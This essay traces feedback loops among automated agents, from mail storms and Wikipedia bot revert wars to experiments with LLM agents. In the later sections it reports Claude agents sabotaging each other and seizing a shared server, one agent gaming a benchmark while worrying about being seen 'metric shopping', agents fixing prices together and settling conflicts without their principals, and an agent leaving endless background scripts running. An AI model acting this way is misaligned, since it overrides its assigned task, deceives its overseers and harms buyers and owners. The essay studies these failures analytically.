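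A second storm at Microsoft, in September 2006, was almost entirely automatic. According to Microsoft's *It’s Bedlam all over again…* (2006), somebody sent a message to a list of 2,500 people with the list's own address in the From line, noticed the mistake and tried to recall the message. Outlook on every member's computer then reported to the sender whether the recall had worked. Because the sender was the list, each of the 2,500 reports went to all 2,500 members, an estimated 6.25 million messages. Members of the list, which dealt with security, also wrote to it to speculate about who was testing the mail servers. Mail backed up for several hours, but the servers kept running. The storm ended after one round because Outlook did not answer the reports with further reports.

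The storm in England's National Health Service (NHS) was far larger. On 14 November 2016, an IT consultant in Croydon emailed what she thought was a group of fewer than 20 people. Digital Health News' *500m emails flood NHS during #replyallgate* (2017) reported that a software configuration error sent the message much further and that the incident produced 500 million emails in 75 minutes. That figure comes from a report by NHS Digital, which was in charge of the system, and also appears in its *Draft Board Minutes* (2017). On the day of the storm, Silicon UK quoted a data specialist's estimate of at least 186 million.

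The higher figure of 500 million emails is plausible. It would mean about 600 messages for each of the 840,000 recipients reported in the BBC's *NHS send-to-all email causes turmoil*, and a doctor told the BBC that hundreds of people had been replying to all. NHS Digital blamed a bug in its supplier's system rather than the consultant, according to Think Digital Partners' *NHS send email gaffe causes chaos* (2016). The supplier stopped the replies by disabling the list, although mail already in the system kept arriving.

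In all three storms, most of the multiplication came from the mailing list, which sent a copy of each message to every member. Any message sent to the NHS list became 840,000, whether a person or a program wrote it. Moore's rules would have done little about Bedlam DL3 or the NHS storm, because they restrain automatic responders and people wrote most of the unnecessary replies. A limit on the size or use of the list works against both automatic and human replies.

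### Why the rules mostly worked

Nobody counts the loops that the mail rules prevent, so their effectiveness is hard to measure. Bernstein reports that qmail's programs have repeatedly stopped loops when other hosts failed, but he wrote those programs, so his report isn't independent. Microsoft shipped Exchange 2010 with automatic replies to outside addresses switched off, years after Moore's standard, so it evidently didn't trust the rules completely. Still, people often send each other automatic holiday replies, and few of these turn into loops like Young's.

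One reason is that the rules work even if some responders don't follow them. A loop between two responders stops if either one doesn't reply. If nine out of ten responders followed the rules and responders were paired at random, only one pair in a hundred would consist of two that didn't. A longer loop continues only if every program on the path breaks the rules. The rules also overlap, so a responder that misses the label may still detect the empty return address or have a record of its earlier reply.

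Automatic responders can also stay silent without doing much harm. If a responder wrongly ignores a message, somebody doesn't learn that Ben is on holiday. Failing to send a bounce is more serious. Klensin describes dropping mail without telling the sender as "extremely dangerous", because people rely on mail either arriving or coming back. Bernstein's double bounces are an attempt to avoid losing mail silently.

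The checks are also easy to program, because a responder only has to read a few header lines and keep a list of addresses. It doesn't need to interpret the message or work out whether a conversation has finished.

All of this works only if the people who write responders choose to comply. When Stuart (2004) announced the new standard to a mailing list of network operators in *RFC3834*, he recommended it to those who like to send "gentle reminders" to subscribers whose responders answer list mail. People can do little about someone else's responder except send a reminder or block its address, as Young did. Leiba and Haardt warn that even a correct label can be lost, because gateways from email to other services, such as text messages, often drop the information that would prevent a loop.

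The scheme works least well when programmers don't know about it. Responders treat mail without an Auto-Submitted line as written by a person, so they will answer messages from a home-made vacation script unless its author adds the line. If the script also keeps no record of whom it has answered, the exchange ends only if the other responder keeps one. Two such scripts that write to each other will continue until somebody notices.

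## Edit wars: agents that undo each other's work

Of the two wiki bots from the first section, one changes "colour" to "color" and the other changes it back. The page can hold only one spelling at a time, so each bot's correction creates an error for the other to correct. A vacation responder can stay silent with little harm, but a wiki bot that held back would leave the page with a spelling its owner considers wrong.

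Agents that undo each other's work have incompatible targets. An agent's target is the set of states it leaves alone, and two targets are incompatible if no state belongs to both. Suppose a room has a heater that runs below 22 degrees and an air conditioner that runs above 18. Both run at 20 degrees, and no temperature switches both off. If the owner swaps the two settings, both machines idle between 18 and 22 degrees. The conflict depends on the combination of settings, since the machines are the same in both cases.

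The programs in a reply loop don't have conflicting goals. Ben's responder told Ann he was away in its first note, and its later notes were redundant but undid nothing. In a revert loop, each program undoes the other's edits, so each achieves its purpose only until the other returns. A label like the one on automatic mail wouldn't resolve the conflict, because a misspelling still needs correcting even if a program wrote it.

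Each edit triggers one counter-edit, so the gain is 1 and traffic on the page doesn't grow. If one bot visits every day and the other once a month, the page changes twice a month, and a reader will nearly always see the daily bot's version.

### Ten years of bot reverts

Wikipedia keeps the past versions of its pages, so researchers can search them for revert loops. *Even good bots fight* (Tsvetkova, García-Gavilanes and colleagues, 2017) analysed all edits in 13 language editions during the encyclopedia's first ten years. The data start in January 2001 and end between February 2010 and October 2011, depending on the edition. These editions include the four largest, and English, German, Spanish, French, Portuguese and Romanian are among the 13.

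To find reverts, they gave each version of an article a hash, a short code that is the same whenever the text is the same. If the fifth version has the same hash as the third, the fifth editor has restored the third version and reverted the fourth editor's change. The method works in any language because it compares only the codes.

The researchers found 6,627 suspected bots by searching for account names containing a variant of "bot" and by using Wikipedia's list of active bots. After checking the accounts' user pages, they kept 1,549 bots, each with a known owner. They treated bots with the same owner as a single bot and ignored reverts between a bot and its owner.

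Over the ten years, bots on English Wikipedia reverted other bots an average of 105 times each, while human editors reverted other people an average of 3 times. The average for bots was 24 on German Wikipedia and 185 on Portuguese. These figures mostly reflect how busy the bots were. Reverts made up a smaller share of bots' edits than of people's, and the gap between German and Portuguese disappeared once Tsvetkova and colleagues accounted for the Portuguese bots' higher number of edits.

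Bots also reverted each other slowly. The typical gap between successive reverts between two bots was about a month, whereas the gaps between people's reverts clustered around two minutes, a day and a year. Tsvetkova and colleagues suggest two reasons. Bots work through articles systematically, while people use tools that alert them to changes on pages they follow. Wikipedia's bot policy also usually requires ten seconds between edits. That still allows 8,640 edits a day, so the time a bot takes to return to the same page probably explains more of the delay.

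The study also measured how evenly the reverts in a pair were divided. If one editor has reverted the other a times and the other has reverted back b times,

imbalance = |a − b| / (a + b)

and

reciprocity = number of turns / (a + b − 1),

where a turn occurs whenever the next revert comes from the other side. Two bots that strictly alternate, with 20 reverts each, have an imbalance of 0 and a reciprocity of 39/39, or 1. A person who reverts someone six times and gets no revert back has an imbalance of 1 and a reciprocity of 0. Pairs of bots tended to be closer to the first pattern, and pairs of people to the second. Bots were most balanced in the smaller editions.

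Tsvetkova and colleagues suggest that bots revert each other because the individual editors who create and run them have no formal way to coordinate. Most of the reverts came from bots that maintained links between language editions, such as the link from the English article on Japan to the French one. Each edition has slightly different naming rules. The same few bots did most of the reverting in all the languages, and the articles with the most bot reverts were also much the same, including those on Estonia, Niels Bohr and Arnold Schwarzenegger.

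Taha Yasseri, one of the four researchers, said in the Oxford Internet Institute's *Our knowledge of how automated agents interact is rather poor* that the result was surprising because the bots were not competing. They followed the same rules and were all meant to improve the encyclopedia. The result is surprising only if a revert is a sign of conflict.

### Conflict or upkeep

In March 2013, a bot named Addbot undid 146,614 edits by other bots on English Wikipedia within 20 days. Addbot was removing redundant links between language editions, since a new central database, Wikidata, now stored those links. Its operator had applied to the Bot Approvals Group, a committee that reviews each proposed bot task, and the group had agreed. *Operationalizing Conflict and Cooperation between Automated Software Agents in Wikipedia* (Geiger and Halfaker, 2017) opens with this case because it looks like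 the largest bot war ever recorded but was not a conflict. Tsvetkova and colleagues' data end before 2013, but their method would have counted these edits as conflict.

Geiger and Halfaker repeated the study with seven editions (English, German, French, Spanish, Portuguese, Japanese and Chinese) and data up to the end of 2016. They used the same hash method to find reverts and counted 561,936 between bots in articles. Half of these undid an edit that was more than 62 days old. In 93.9% of cases, the bot whose edit was undone never reverted the other bot on that article.

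This last figure seems to contradict the finding that bots' reverts are well balanced because the two studies counted different things. Tsvetkova and colleagues counted each pair's reverts across the whole encyclopedia. If one bot undoes another's edit to the article on Estonia, and months later the second undoes the first's edit to the article on Niels Bohr, the pair counts as balanced, although neither bot responded to the other. Geiger and Halfaker counted reverts article by article, which is the better test for a loop because both agents in a revert loop must act on the same object.

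They traced one of the supposed fights, between Xqbot and DarknessBot, through the history of a page on relations between Japan and the United States. In July 2008, an editor changed the hyphen in the article's title to a longer dash, and the old title became a redirect, a page that only sends readers to the new one. In February 2009, another editor put spaces around the dash. The old title now led to a page that was itself a redirect, and within five hours Xqbot had pointed it straight at the newest title. In September, a third editor removed the spaces, and DarknessBot repaired the redirect in the same way.

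DarknessBot's repair restored the exact text of July 2008, so the hash method counts it as a revert of Xqbot. The same renaming produced 24 more such "reverts" within minutes. But both bots ran the same published code to make redirects lead directly to the article, so either bot would have made the other's edits in its place.

To find out how common such cases were, Geiger and Halfaker used the short notes that bots attach to their edits. English Wikipedia requires bot developers to describe the task in these notes. The researchers wrote more than 60 text patterns that matched particular kinds of work, checked random samples of the edits each pattern caught, and looked for new patterns among the rest. The English results, with some of the smaller categories combined, were:

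| Kind of revert between bots | Share in English articles | What sets it off |
|---|---|---|
| Links between language editions | 49.35% | An editor renames a page, or Wikidata takes over the links |
| Double redirects | 45.15% | An editor renames a page |
| Categories and various notices | 1.25% | Editors rename a category, or an article's condition changes |
| Page-protection notices | 1.16% | An administrator locks a page, or the lock expires |
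| Other routine work | 0.23% | Mostly decisions by editors |
| Identified conflicts | 1.39% | Mostly the other bot's edit |
| Note mentions "revert" | 0.41% | Unclear |
| Unclassified | 1.07% | Unclear |

The first check for a feedback loop is whether it continues without outside input, and this distinguishes most of these rows. If nobody renamed a page, the redirect bots would have nothing to repair. Bots that post and remove protection notices can undo each other for years on a page that administrators often lock, but each round starts with an administrator's action.

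Across all seven editions, 3.5% of the article reverts were unclassified, belonged to an identified conflict or had "revert" in the note. Geiger and Halfaker therefore concluded that no more than 4% were real conflict. For a narrower estimate, they kept only reverts that came within 180 days and belonged to a pair with more than one revert on the same page. After they removed the routine work, 3,007 reverts remained, about 0.5% of the total.

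The narrower estimate depends on the labels, because the same filter also selected about 27,600 reverts that had been labeled routine based on the patterns. Even if all of those were conflicts, the share would be about 5.5%.

The replication has other limits. A note records what the developer meant the bot to do, which isn't always what it did. Both researchers were long-standing Wikipedians, and one worked for the Wikimedia Foundation, which supports the site, so they knew enough to interpret the edits but were not outsiders. They knew English Wikipedia best, and nearly all the conflicts they identified were there. The 2013 clean-up also affects the percentages, since that year accounts for 99,694 of the 244,793 English reverts. Leaving it out would raise the share of identified conflicts from 1.39% to at most about 2.3%.

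These objections don't show that Wikipedia's bots fight on a large scale. The two studies largely agree on the facts, including that bots maintaining links between languages made most of the reverts. They differ on what a revert between such bots means, and Geiger and Halfaker support their reading with case histories that the earlier study lacks. The earlier study's explanation is also doubtful, because English Wikipedia has had some form of Bot Approvals Group since 2004 and any administrator can block a malfunctioning bot. But approval didn't prevent every conflict, and the few real ones show how a revert loop works.

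### Four real conflicts

MathBot maintained 54 alphabetical index pages of mathematicians and mathematical topics, and FrescoBot tidied the code behind links. A Wikipedia link can include separate display text, which readers see instead of the article's title. MathBot always included this text, even when it was identical to the title, and FrescoBot removed it whenever it was identical.

The loop started when an article entered one of the mathematics categories. On its next daily run, MathBot linked to the article from the matching index page, writing the title twice in the link. FrescoBot edited the page every month or two and deleted the repetition. MathBot restored it at its next daily update, and it stayed there until FrescoBot's next edit.

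Geiger and Halfaker counted 41 reverts between April 2010 and October 2012. That makes about 20 full rounds, or one every six weeks, which fits FrescoBot's schedule. Readers wouldn't have noticed, because both forms of the link look the same on the page. The developers didn't disagree about the links, and one of them fixed the problem once somebody raised it on a discussion page.

A second conflict over the same index pages did involve a disagreement. MathBot also listed redirects and disambiguation pages, which point readers to several articles with similar names. Mathematics editors used the full list to organise their work, but English Wikipedia discourages such links in articles, and other bots kept replacing them. MathBot's developer wanted an exception, and the editors behind the other bots refused. After two months and 17,500 words of debate, they settled on two sets of lists. The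 public set followed the general rule, and the mathematics editors kept a complete set in their own project area. The bots still had different targets, but these no longer applied to the same pages.

Another clash occurred in August 2009, after editors decided to rename the category "Super NES games" to "Super Nintendo Entertainment System games" and an administrator told Cydebot to move the articles. The administrator forgot to delete an old redirect from the long name to the short one. RussBot, which follows such redirects, moved the articles back, and Cydebot moved them again. RussBot's developer was watching, found the redirect and removed it.

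The fastest conflict came from a programming error. AnomieBOT repaired broken references, and CyberBot II added links to archived copies when the web page behind a reference had disappeared. These tasks were compatible, since an intact reference could also have an archive link. But in July 2016, a bug made CyberBot II delete part of the reference instead of adding the link. AnomieBOT restored the missing part, CyberBot II deleted it again, and one article went through 41 reverts in four days. Across 15 pages, the two bots reverted each other 396 times. In its notes, CyberBot II continued to describe its edits as rescuing a source. When other editors complained, its developer switched it off, fixed it and restarted it.

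Agents can have incompatible targets because of a difference in style, a dispute between owners, an outdated instruction or a bug. The edit history looks similar in each case. In every conflict that Geiger and Halfaker examined, other Wikipedians had already found and resolved the problem, although the one between MathBot and FrescoBot took them more than two years.

### Three agents, one backend

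Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which three copies of the same Claude model had incompatible targets. Each had to rewrite the same backend, the part of a software service that runs on a server, from Python into a different language. The languages were Go, Rust and TypeScript, according to TechRadar's *Why are ‘paranoid’ Claude agents launching a turf war*. Each agent worked from its own virtual machine, a computer simulated in software, and the backend ran on a fourth. None of the agents knew at first that the others existed.

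Anthropic ran 120 episodes with each model and watched each episode for up to four hours. With every model tested, agents soon interpreted each other's changes as deliberate obstruction and began to sabotage the other agents' work while protecting their own.

The researchers sorted the episodes into four groups by outcome. An episode ended by force if one agent shut the others out of the server, by passivity if all but one gave up, and in a truce if all three agreed on a solution, such as standing down. The remaining episodes never settled.

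Results varied widely between models. With Mythos 5, about 118 of the 120 episodes (98%) ended in a truce. With the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, most episodes ended by force or didn't settle, and dozens were still unresolved after four hours. Most episodes with Opus 4.8 and the Mythos models settled within two hours.

In some episodes with Mythos Preview and Mythos 5, one agent won by force, then reversed what it had done and made peace with the others. The count of final outcomes therefore understates how often these models used force. Anthropic concludes that more capable models aren't necessarily better coordinated and can act forcefully sooner. It attributes the behaviour of Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 to a repeated failure to consider what the other agents were trying to do.

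In many of the truces, the agents recognised that they had conflicting instructions, cleaned up after themselves, left apologies and asked for a person to step in. In several episodes with Mythos 5, they settled the conflict themselves with a contest over which version of the backend performed best. The Rust agent looked for measures that seemed neutral but would probably favour Rust, and its written reasoning included a reminder to be "careful not to be seen as metric shopping". The other two agents lost and conceded.

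A contest ends the loop, but two of the three assigned migrations don't happen, and nobody asked the people who assigned them. Agreement between agents can also harm outsiders. In a pricing game from the same report, between three and eight agents sold goods with identical wholesale costs. When they had a private channel, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round, and even without one they matched each other's prices to the penny through the public listings. Either way, they avoided a price war that would have lowered prices for buyers.

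The results are not a reliable forecast of how agents will behave in real use. Anthropic was studying its own models. It deliberately assigned conflicting tasks and gave the agents broad rights over the shared server, so each could interfere with the others from the start. The 120 episodes per model all repeat one scenario, so the percentages are fairly precise for that scenario but weak evidence about others. Anthropic says that behaviour it had seen in real use inspired the experiment, but it does not estimate how often such conflicts occur.

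The set-up isn't far-fetched, though. The administrator who updated Cydebot's instructions but forgot RussBot's created the same kind of clash by accident. Jeremiah Fowler, a security researcher quoted by TechRadar, thinks two agents could cause a security incident because neither understands the other's intent or authority. An agent whose work has been undone has to infer whether the cause was a fault, an attack or another agent with different instructions.

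### When the next move can change

MathBot made the same edit in October 2012 as in April 2010. A bot with fixed rules repeats its edit no matter how often it fails, so the harm in each round stays the same, and anyone who reads the page history can predict what it will do next. But the bot can't end the conflict itself, and in all four Wikipedia cases a person had to change a program, an instruction or the pages involved.

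An LLM agent has the result of its last attempt in its context and can choose a different action. When its change to the backend disappears, it can look for the cause. Depending on what it finds, it may protect its next change more aggressively or write to the other agents. In Anthropic's experiment, agents did both, sometimes within one episode. This makes the conflict harder to predict and potentially more damaging, but the agents can also end it without waiting for a developer to notice.

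The comparison is loose because the evidence on fixed-rule bots comes from more than a decade of ordinary work on a public site, while the evidence on LLM agents comes from four-hour trials. Anthropic also gave its agents wider powers than Wikipedia's bots, which could do little besides edit pages, and this may explain part of the difference.

Agents can lose work to each other even when they share a goal and have compatible instructions. In another experiment from the same report, groups of up to 80 agents had 12 hours to build a text-based fantasy game. They submitted changes as pull requests, which are proposals to add code to the common version. With 80 agents, Sonnet 4.6 opened 876 pull requests and Opus 4.6 opened 980, but few made it into the game. The proposals often conflicted, and the agents then abandoned them.

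Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview got most of their changes accepted, largely because each agent kept to its own files. This separation resembles the compromise over MathBot's lists. Only Sonnet 5 combined a high acceptance rate with substantial work on shared files. But the acceptance rate doesn't measure quality, and Anthropic judged every model's games to be bad.

### Rivalry over capacity

Agents can also interfere with each other without changing each other's work. In one of Anthropic's experiments, agents managed queues of jobs for a system that could handle only a limited number. Because they had no other way to coordinate, they started background programs that requested a place as often as 30 times a second. In one run, the system received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117 jobs.

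Agents can compete for a system's capacity even when their jobs would never conflict on a page. If ten agents each send one request a second and the system picks requests at random, each agent has a one-in-ten chance of getting the next slot. If one agent sends 30 requests a second while the other nine still send one, its chance rises to 30 in 39, or about 77%. If all ten send 30, each agent's chance returns to one in ten, and the system has to handle 300 requests a second instead of ten.

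Copies of one model are especially likely to conflict, because they tend to choose the same solution. In an early version of that experiment, 30 agents started building the fantasy game at the same moment, and 18 of them created a branch, a separate line of work on the code, with the same name. Anthropic expects agents in real use to vary more, since they will have different contexts and won't all run on the same model. It suggests giving agents a common forum where they can agree on rules for sharing a resource, but says this depends on their instructions and on how readily the model cooperates.

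The flood of requests was a feedback loop if the agents sped up because they were crowding one another out, since each agent's requests would then have driven the others to send more. If each agent would have sent 30 requests a second anyway, the system was simply overloaded, like the ticket server with a hundred thousand buyers. Anthropic reports the totals but not how the rate changed over time, so either explanation could be right.

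## Conversations between language models that do not end

Two LLM agents can keep replying to each other even when they agree about everything. Suppose Ann and Ben each use an agent that arranges meetings by email. Ann's agent proposes Tuesday at ten and Ben's agent accepts, which completes the job. Ann's agent then thanks Ben's, which replies that it was a pleasure and wishes them both a productive meeting. Ann's agent returns the wish, Ben's agent thanks it, and the exchange continues. Each message is a suitable reply to the one before, although none after the first two is useful.

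Moore's rules for mail don't help here, because a scheduling agent has to answer other agents, sometimes several times in an hour. It has to work out from each message's content whether the other side still needs an answer.

### A reply to every message

A chat model marks the end of each message it writes, and the program running it then delivers the message. The mark doesn't indicate whether the conversation is over. If the program calls the model every time the other side writes, the model has no obvious way to stay silent. In principle it could return an empty message by marking the end immediately. But developers train chat models mostly on conversations in which a person has just written and expects an answer, so models probably see few empty replies in training and are unlikely to produce one.

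Shapira and colleagues saw the effect in their two-week trial. One of their agents, Ash, had published a document that named six researchers without their consent. One of the six demanded a series of concessions to make up for it, and finally told Ash to leave the chat server. Ash agreed and announced more than a dozen times that it was done responding, but it answered whenever somebody new addressed it. It could not filter incoming messages or halt its own processing, and only an administrator could remove it from the server. Shapira and colleagues conclude that even a perfectly calibrated agent would have failed without an explicit way to opt out.

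OpenClaw, the software these agents ran on, lets an agent send nothing when a timed check, called the heartbeat, wakes it and nothing needs attention. The model still writes a message, but it is a fixed phrase, which the software discards.

An agent can also fail to recognise a message it has already dealt with. During the same trial, people told an agent to check its email and respond when appropriate, and it repeatedly answered mails it had answered before. The instruction hadn't specified when a mail was finished. The researchers needed several days of revisions to get this simple instruction right. They first asked the agent to devise its own record of earlier replies, then restricted it to unread mail.

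### How people hang up

People have a similar problem on the telephone, where each remark invites another. Usually, one of them offers to end the call by saying something like "All right, then", which raises no new subject. Researchers who study conversation call this a pre-closing. The other person can accept by saying "OK" or bring up something they have forgotten. Once both are ready to finish, they say goodbye and hang up. Because both had a say in ending the call, each knows by then that the other won't take silence as rudeness.

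Email and text messages have no equivalent of hanging up, so people end a conversation by not answering. If Ann writes "Thanks, see you on Tuesday", Ben can decide that it needs no reply without offending her.

Language models can write all the words in this procedure, since their training text is full of them, but a simple chat program lacks the last step, in which both sides stop. When Ben's agent says goodbye, Ann's agent receives it as a new message, and the program calls the model to answer it, most naturally with another goodbye.

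The earlier steps may go wrong as well. Chat assistants often end a message by offering more help or asking a question, which suits a person who may want something else. Between two agents, this has the opposite effect of a pre-closing, because it invites another reply. If both agents do this, one of them always has something to respond to.

### Ash and Flux

In the trial by Shapira and colleagues, a researcher deliberately tried to start an endless exchange between Ash and another agent, Flux. Both ran on Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and had the same owner. Each had its own always-on virtual machine, on which it could run any command. The researcher, who was not the owner, reached the agents through the chat service Discord. OpenClaw's security advice is not to give untrusted people this kind of access, so the trial shows what can happen when an owner ignores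 it.

The researcher made four attempts. In the first, the researcher told Ash to keep checking its files for recent changes until nothing had changed. Ash applied this stopping condition sensibly. It found one changed file, waited about three minutes with growing pauses between checks, and stopped.

The second attempt was designed so that the condition could never hold. Ash was to write the time of its latest check into a file and watch the same file for signs that it had gone stale, so every check would change the file. Ash handed this task to two background scripts that ran in endless loops, one monitoring the file and the other updating it, and reported that the set-up was complete. When the researcher asked what would happen with ten files, Ash correctly listed wasted resources and processes that would be hard to stop later. It left its two scripts running and offered to build a version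 that could handle more files.

Each of these scripts was a single program stuck in its own loop, and it would have kept running without Flux. Such scripts are also harder to notice than a conversation in a chat channel, where every message is visible. A background script may run for months without the server's owner knowing about it.

The third attempt brought in Flux, which spent six minutes mistaking its own posts for those of a second copy of itself. Ash described the mistake accurately but didn't intervene. Flux eventually corrected the mistake and ended the conversation.

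In the fourth attempt, the researcher gave both agents a question about how agents coordinate and told them to answer each other's posts with their thoughts and a follow-up question. Ash and Flux then jointly designed a protocol for coordinating agents and wrote it up as a skill, a set of instructions that an agent can reuse. Flux also scheduled a job to check for new messages from Ash indefinitely.

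Shapira and colleagues first reported that this exchange lasted at least nine days, used about 60,000 tokens and continued until the owner intervened. In the later version of their paper, they report that it lasted about one hour on 8 February, after which the agents stopped their own scheduled jobs. They no longer give a number of tokens. They also keep a public page of corrections that came from comparing the paper with the agents' logs, which is probably how they found this error. The shorter figure is more reliable, although the study's website still lists the case as "The Infinite Loop".

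One hour is much weaker evidence of a runaway conversation than nine days. The instructions also explain why the exchange lasted as long as it did. An agent told to answer every post and add a question to every answer has a gain of 1, so the case is weak evidence of whether two agents would start such an exchange on their own. More interestingly, Ash and Flux stopped without being told to, by removing the jobs that woke them. A goodbye would have been another message to answer, but an agent that controls its own timers can turn off the jobs that wake it.

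Faulty timers may have left the agents with less of a loop to end. Scheduled jobs often failed early in the trial, until an upgrade that the paper dates to 10 February, two days after the exchange. The timeline on Shapira and colleagues' website dates the upgrade to 8 February, the day of the exchange, so it is unclear whether jobs were still failing then.

The researchers were looking for weaknesses and did not estimate how often they occur. Their case shows that someone with no authority over two agents can make them spend their owner's money exchanging messages. It also shows that an exchange can give the agents new reasons to continue it. Nobody had asked for a coordination protocol, but once the agents had begun one, each message could add to it, and an observer would have struggled to tell this from useful work.

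### From conversation to repetition

Most conversations between models don't produce a protocol. In *Convergence of Outputs When Two Large Language Models Interact in a Multi-Agentic Setup*, Maiti, Nimmagadda and colleagues (2025) let Mistral Nemo Base 2407 and Llama 2 13B, trained by different companies, answer each other with no outside input after an opening sentence. The 50 opening sentences came in equal numbers from Wikipedia, news articles, scientific papers, novels and a list written by GPT-4o. Each model read only the other's latest text and added at most 50 tokens. Each conversation lasted 25 turns, with one model writing one text per turn.

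By the researchers' count, 35 of the 50 conversations became repetitive before the end. One opened with something odd about train stations at night, moved on to coffee shops, and ended as a list of places the narrator likes to go, including the local grocery store, the local pharmacy and the local post office. Once one model had produced repetitive text like this, the other tended to reproduce it. The remaining 15 conversations avoided repetition, but some wandered far from the opening or jumped abruptly to program code or numbers.

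Repetition is hard to escape in this set-up because each model's next text depends only on the text it is given. If both models tend to copy a certain phrase, each copy puts the other model in the same situation again. If each has a 98% chance of copying the phrase, the repetition lasts 50 texts on average before one of them writes something new, which is as long as one of these entire conversations.

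These results transfer poorly to agents like Ann's and Ben's. Both models were base models, which continue a text but haven't had the further training that makes a chat assistant. They had no instructions and no memory of the conversation beyond the latest text, and the limit of 50 tokens often cut them off in mid-sentence. A base model can also get stuck when it continues its own writing, and Maiti and colleagues ran only pairs, so it isn't clear how much the second model contributed. The program ran all 25 turns regardless of what the models wrote, so the experiment only shows how a conversation develops when it has to continue.

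### Two copies of Claude

Chat-trained models seem to drift too, though in a different direction. In the interview *Claude Finds God*, Jake Eaton said to two Anthropic researchers, Bowman and Fish, that two copies of Claude converge after enough turns on a state that "sounds a lot like Buddhism or Eastern mysticism". Anthropic had reported this behaviour when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. It is called the spiritual bliss attractor. An attractor is a state that a system settles into from many different starting points.

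A forum post, *‘Spiritual bliss’ attractor state*, reproduces the last part of such a conversation. One message expresses gratitude and closes with "Namaste". The reply returns the greeting and adds a remark in brackets about perfect stillness. An emoji of folded hands follows, then the word "Silence" and then "Perfect stillness", both in brackets. The text continues with almost nothing left to respond to, since a model that has to return a message can't stay silent. The poster roughly estimates that about 100% of open-ended conversations between two copies of Claude 4 go this way, but a single transcript can't confirm it.

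The result changes when the model can end the conversation. Anthropic reports in the system card for Claude Opus 4, a document on the model's safety and behaviour, that Claude ended conversations with itself at turn 7 on average. If the chance of ending were the same at every turn, it would be one in seven, and only about 1% of conversations would get past turn 30. The system card gives only the average, so the true pattern may be less regular.

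If each agent has a one-in-seven chance of ending the conversation on each of its turns, the conversation lasts seven turns on average. If only one agent can end it and the other always replies, the average is about 14. An agent that can end the conversation therefore protects its owner reasonably well, even when its partner can't.

Anthropic used turn 7 as the cut-off for a larger test of when Claude chooses to leave. Another copy of Claude played 850 invented users, and Claude could end the conversation at any time. How often it left early depended on what the user wrote. It left most often when the user asked for harmful or sexual content or for help with violating someone's privacy, and least often during ordinary work such as coding or explaining a concept. However, Anthropic designed the test to study which conversations Claude avoids, and it included no category for pleasant exchanges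 that had already served their purpose, like the one between Ann's and Ben's agents.

Two Claude-based agents also drifted in a real business. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a small shop in the company's San Francisco office, run by a modified Claude named Claudius. The shop lost money at first, and for the second phase Claudius got a boss, an agent named Seymour Cash. According to the news site The Decoder, developers later found chat logs showing that the two had spent their nights discussing "eternal transcendence".

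These agents had roles, a supply chain and customers, so such talk can arise without an experimenter asking for free conversation. At night, though, they may have had nothing to do, which would make their situation more like the open-ended conversations than it seems. The report of the logs doesn't establish that the exchanges would have continued indefinitely. Apparently nobody was reading them as they happened, since the developers found them only afterwards.

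### Mirroring the partner

A conversation between agents can also go wrong even if it finishes on time. *Echoing* (Shekkizhar, Cosentino and colleagues, 2025) studies agents that abandon their assigned role and take on their partner's. In one example, a customer's agent negotiating for a hotel room begins to write like the hotel. It proposes a package, and the hotel's agent accepts without pointing out that the roles have been reversed.

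The experiments covered hotel bookings, car sales and buying supplies for a business, with medical consultations as an additional case. A customer's agent and a seller's agent each had private instructions, their own tools and a score to maximise. The researchers tested 22 versions of the customer's agent, counting each level of reasoning effort separately, against three versions of the seller's, for a total of 66 configurations, and ran more than 2,500 conversations. A second model, GPT-4o, read each completed conversation and judged whether either agent had stepped out of its role.

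Depending on the model and the kind of transaction, echoing occurred in between 5% and 70% of the conversations. Some of the averages were:

| Customer's agent | Conversations with echoing |
|---|---|
| Models without reasoning | 37.7% |
| Reasoning models, low effort | 32.7% |
| Reasoning models, medium effort | 32.8% |
| Reasoning models, high effort | 32.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11.5% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 9.1% |

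More reasoning made no difference, and the two small open models did better than many larger commercial ones. Shekkizhar and colleagues infer that training data and chat training matter more than size. Customers' agents echoed more often than sellers' agents, possibly because the training text has more examples of companies serving customers than of assistants acting as customers. A model trained to help whoever writes to it may also bargain poorly against them.

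Echoing typically appeared after seven or more turns. The researchers tried to prevent it with clearer instructions. The strictest version told the customer's agent that it represented only the customer and wasn't responsible for the hotel's revenue. This reduced echoing but didn't eliminate it. Structured responses, which require an agent to answer in a fixed format, lowered the rate to 9%.

The lowest rates are uncertain. People who checked 150 of the conversations agreed with GPT-4o's verdict in 91.1% of cases, and an error rate of almost 9% is about as large as the rate of echoing that remained with structured responses. The true rate there could be close to zero if most of the errors were false alarms, or considerably higher if most were missed cases. Such errors do not easily explain the difference between 9% and a third.

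This study shows that mirroring and failing to stop are separate problems. Every agent had a tool for ending the conversation, and 93.2% of the conversations reached a completed transaction. The researchers looked for echoing only among those, so every case they counted came from a conversation that had achieved its purpose, at least formally. They also stopped any conversation once both agents had taken 12 turns, so very long exchanges were impossible.

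An agent can also keep representing its user but fail to end the conversation, as Ann's agent does in the exchange of thanks. It has booked the meeting she wanted, but it keeps answering. A limit on turns would end that exchange without harming anyone, but it would not help a customer whose agent had already accepted the seller's terms. Someone who measures only whether conversations finish would count the hotel booking as a success.

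The two problems may still be connected. An agent's assignment normally determines when it should leave. A customer's agent, for example, has no reason to stay once it has a suitable room. If it has adopted the hotel's aims, it might instead keep suggesting upgrades. If both agents come to share an outlook, neither is likely to object to the conversation's direction or to its continuing. The experiments were limited to 12 turns, so they can't show whether this happens.

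### Does a human partner make the difference?

Shekkizhar and colleagues offer a general explanation for such failures. A person talking to a model continually steers the conversation through corrections, new information and signs of impatience. When two agents talk, only their instructions and each other's messages guide the conversation. On this view, a chat model has always depended on the person to keep the conversation on course and to end it, and this dependence becomes visible when a second model replaces the person.

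In ordinary chat products, the program waits after every answer, and the conversation ends when the user stops writing. The model never has to end it, so its developers had little reason to teach it how. Shekkizhar and colleagues note that the training done after the basic model is complete is usually designed for use by people, and they suspect that this training may cause models to accommodate their partners too much. The behavior of Seymour Cash, Claudius's boss, fits this suspicion. It approved about eight of Claudius's requests to give customers special deals for every one it refused.

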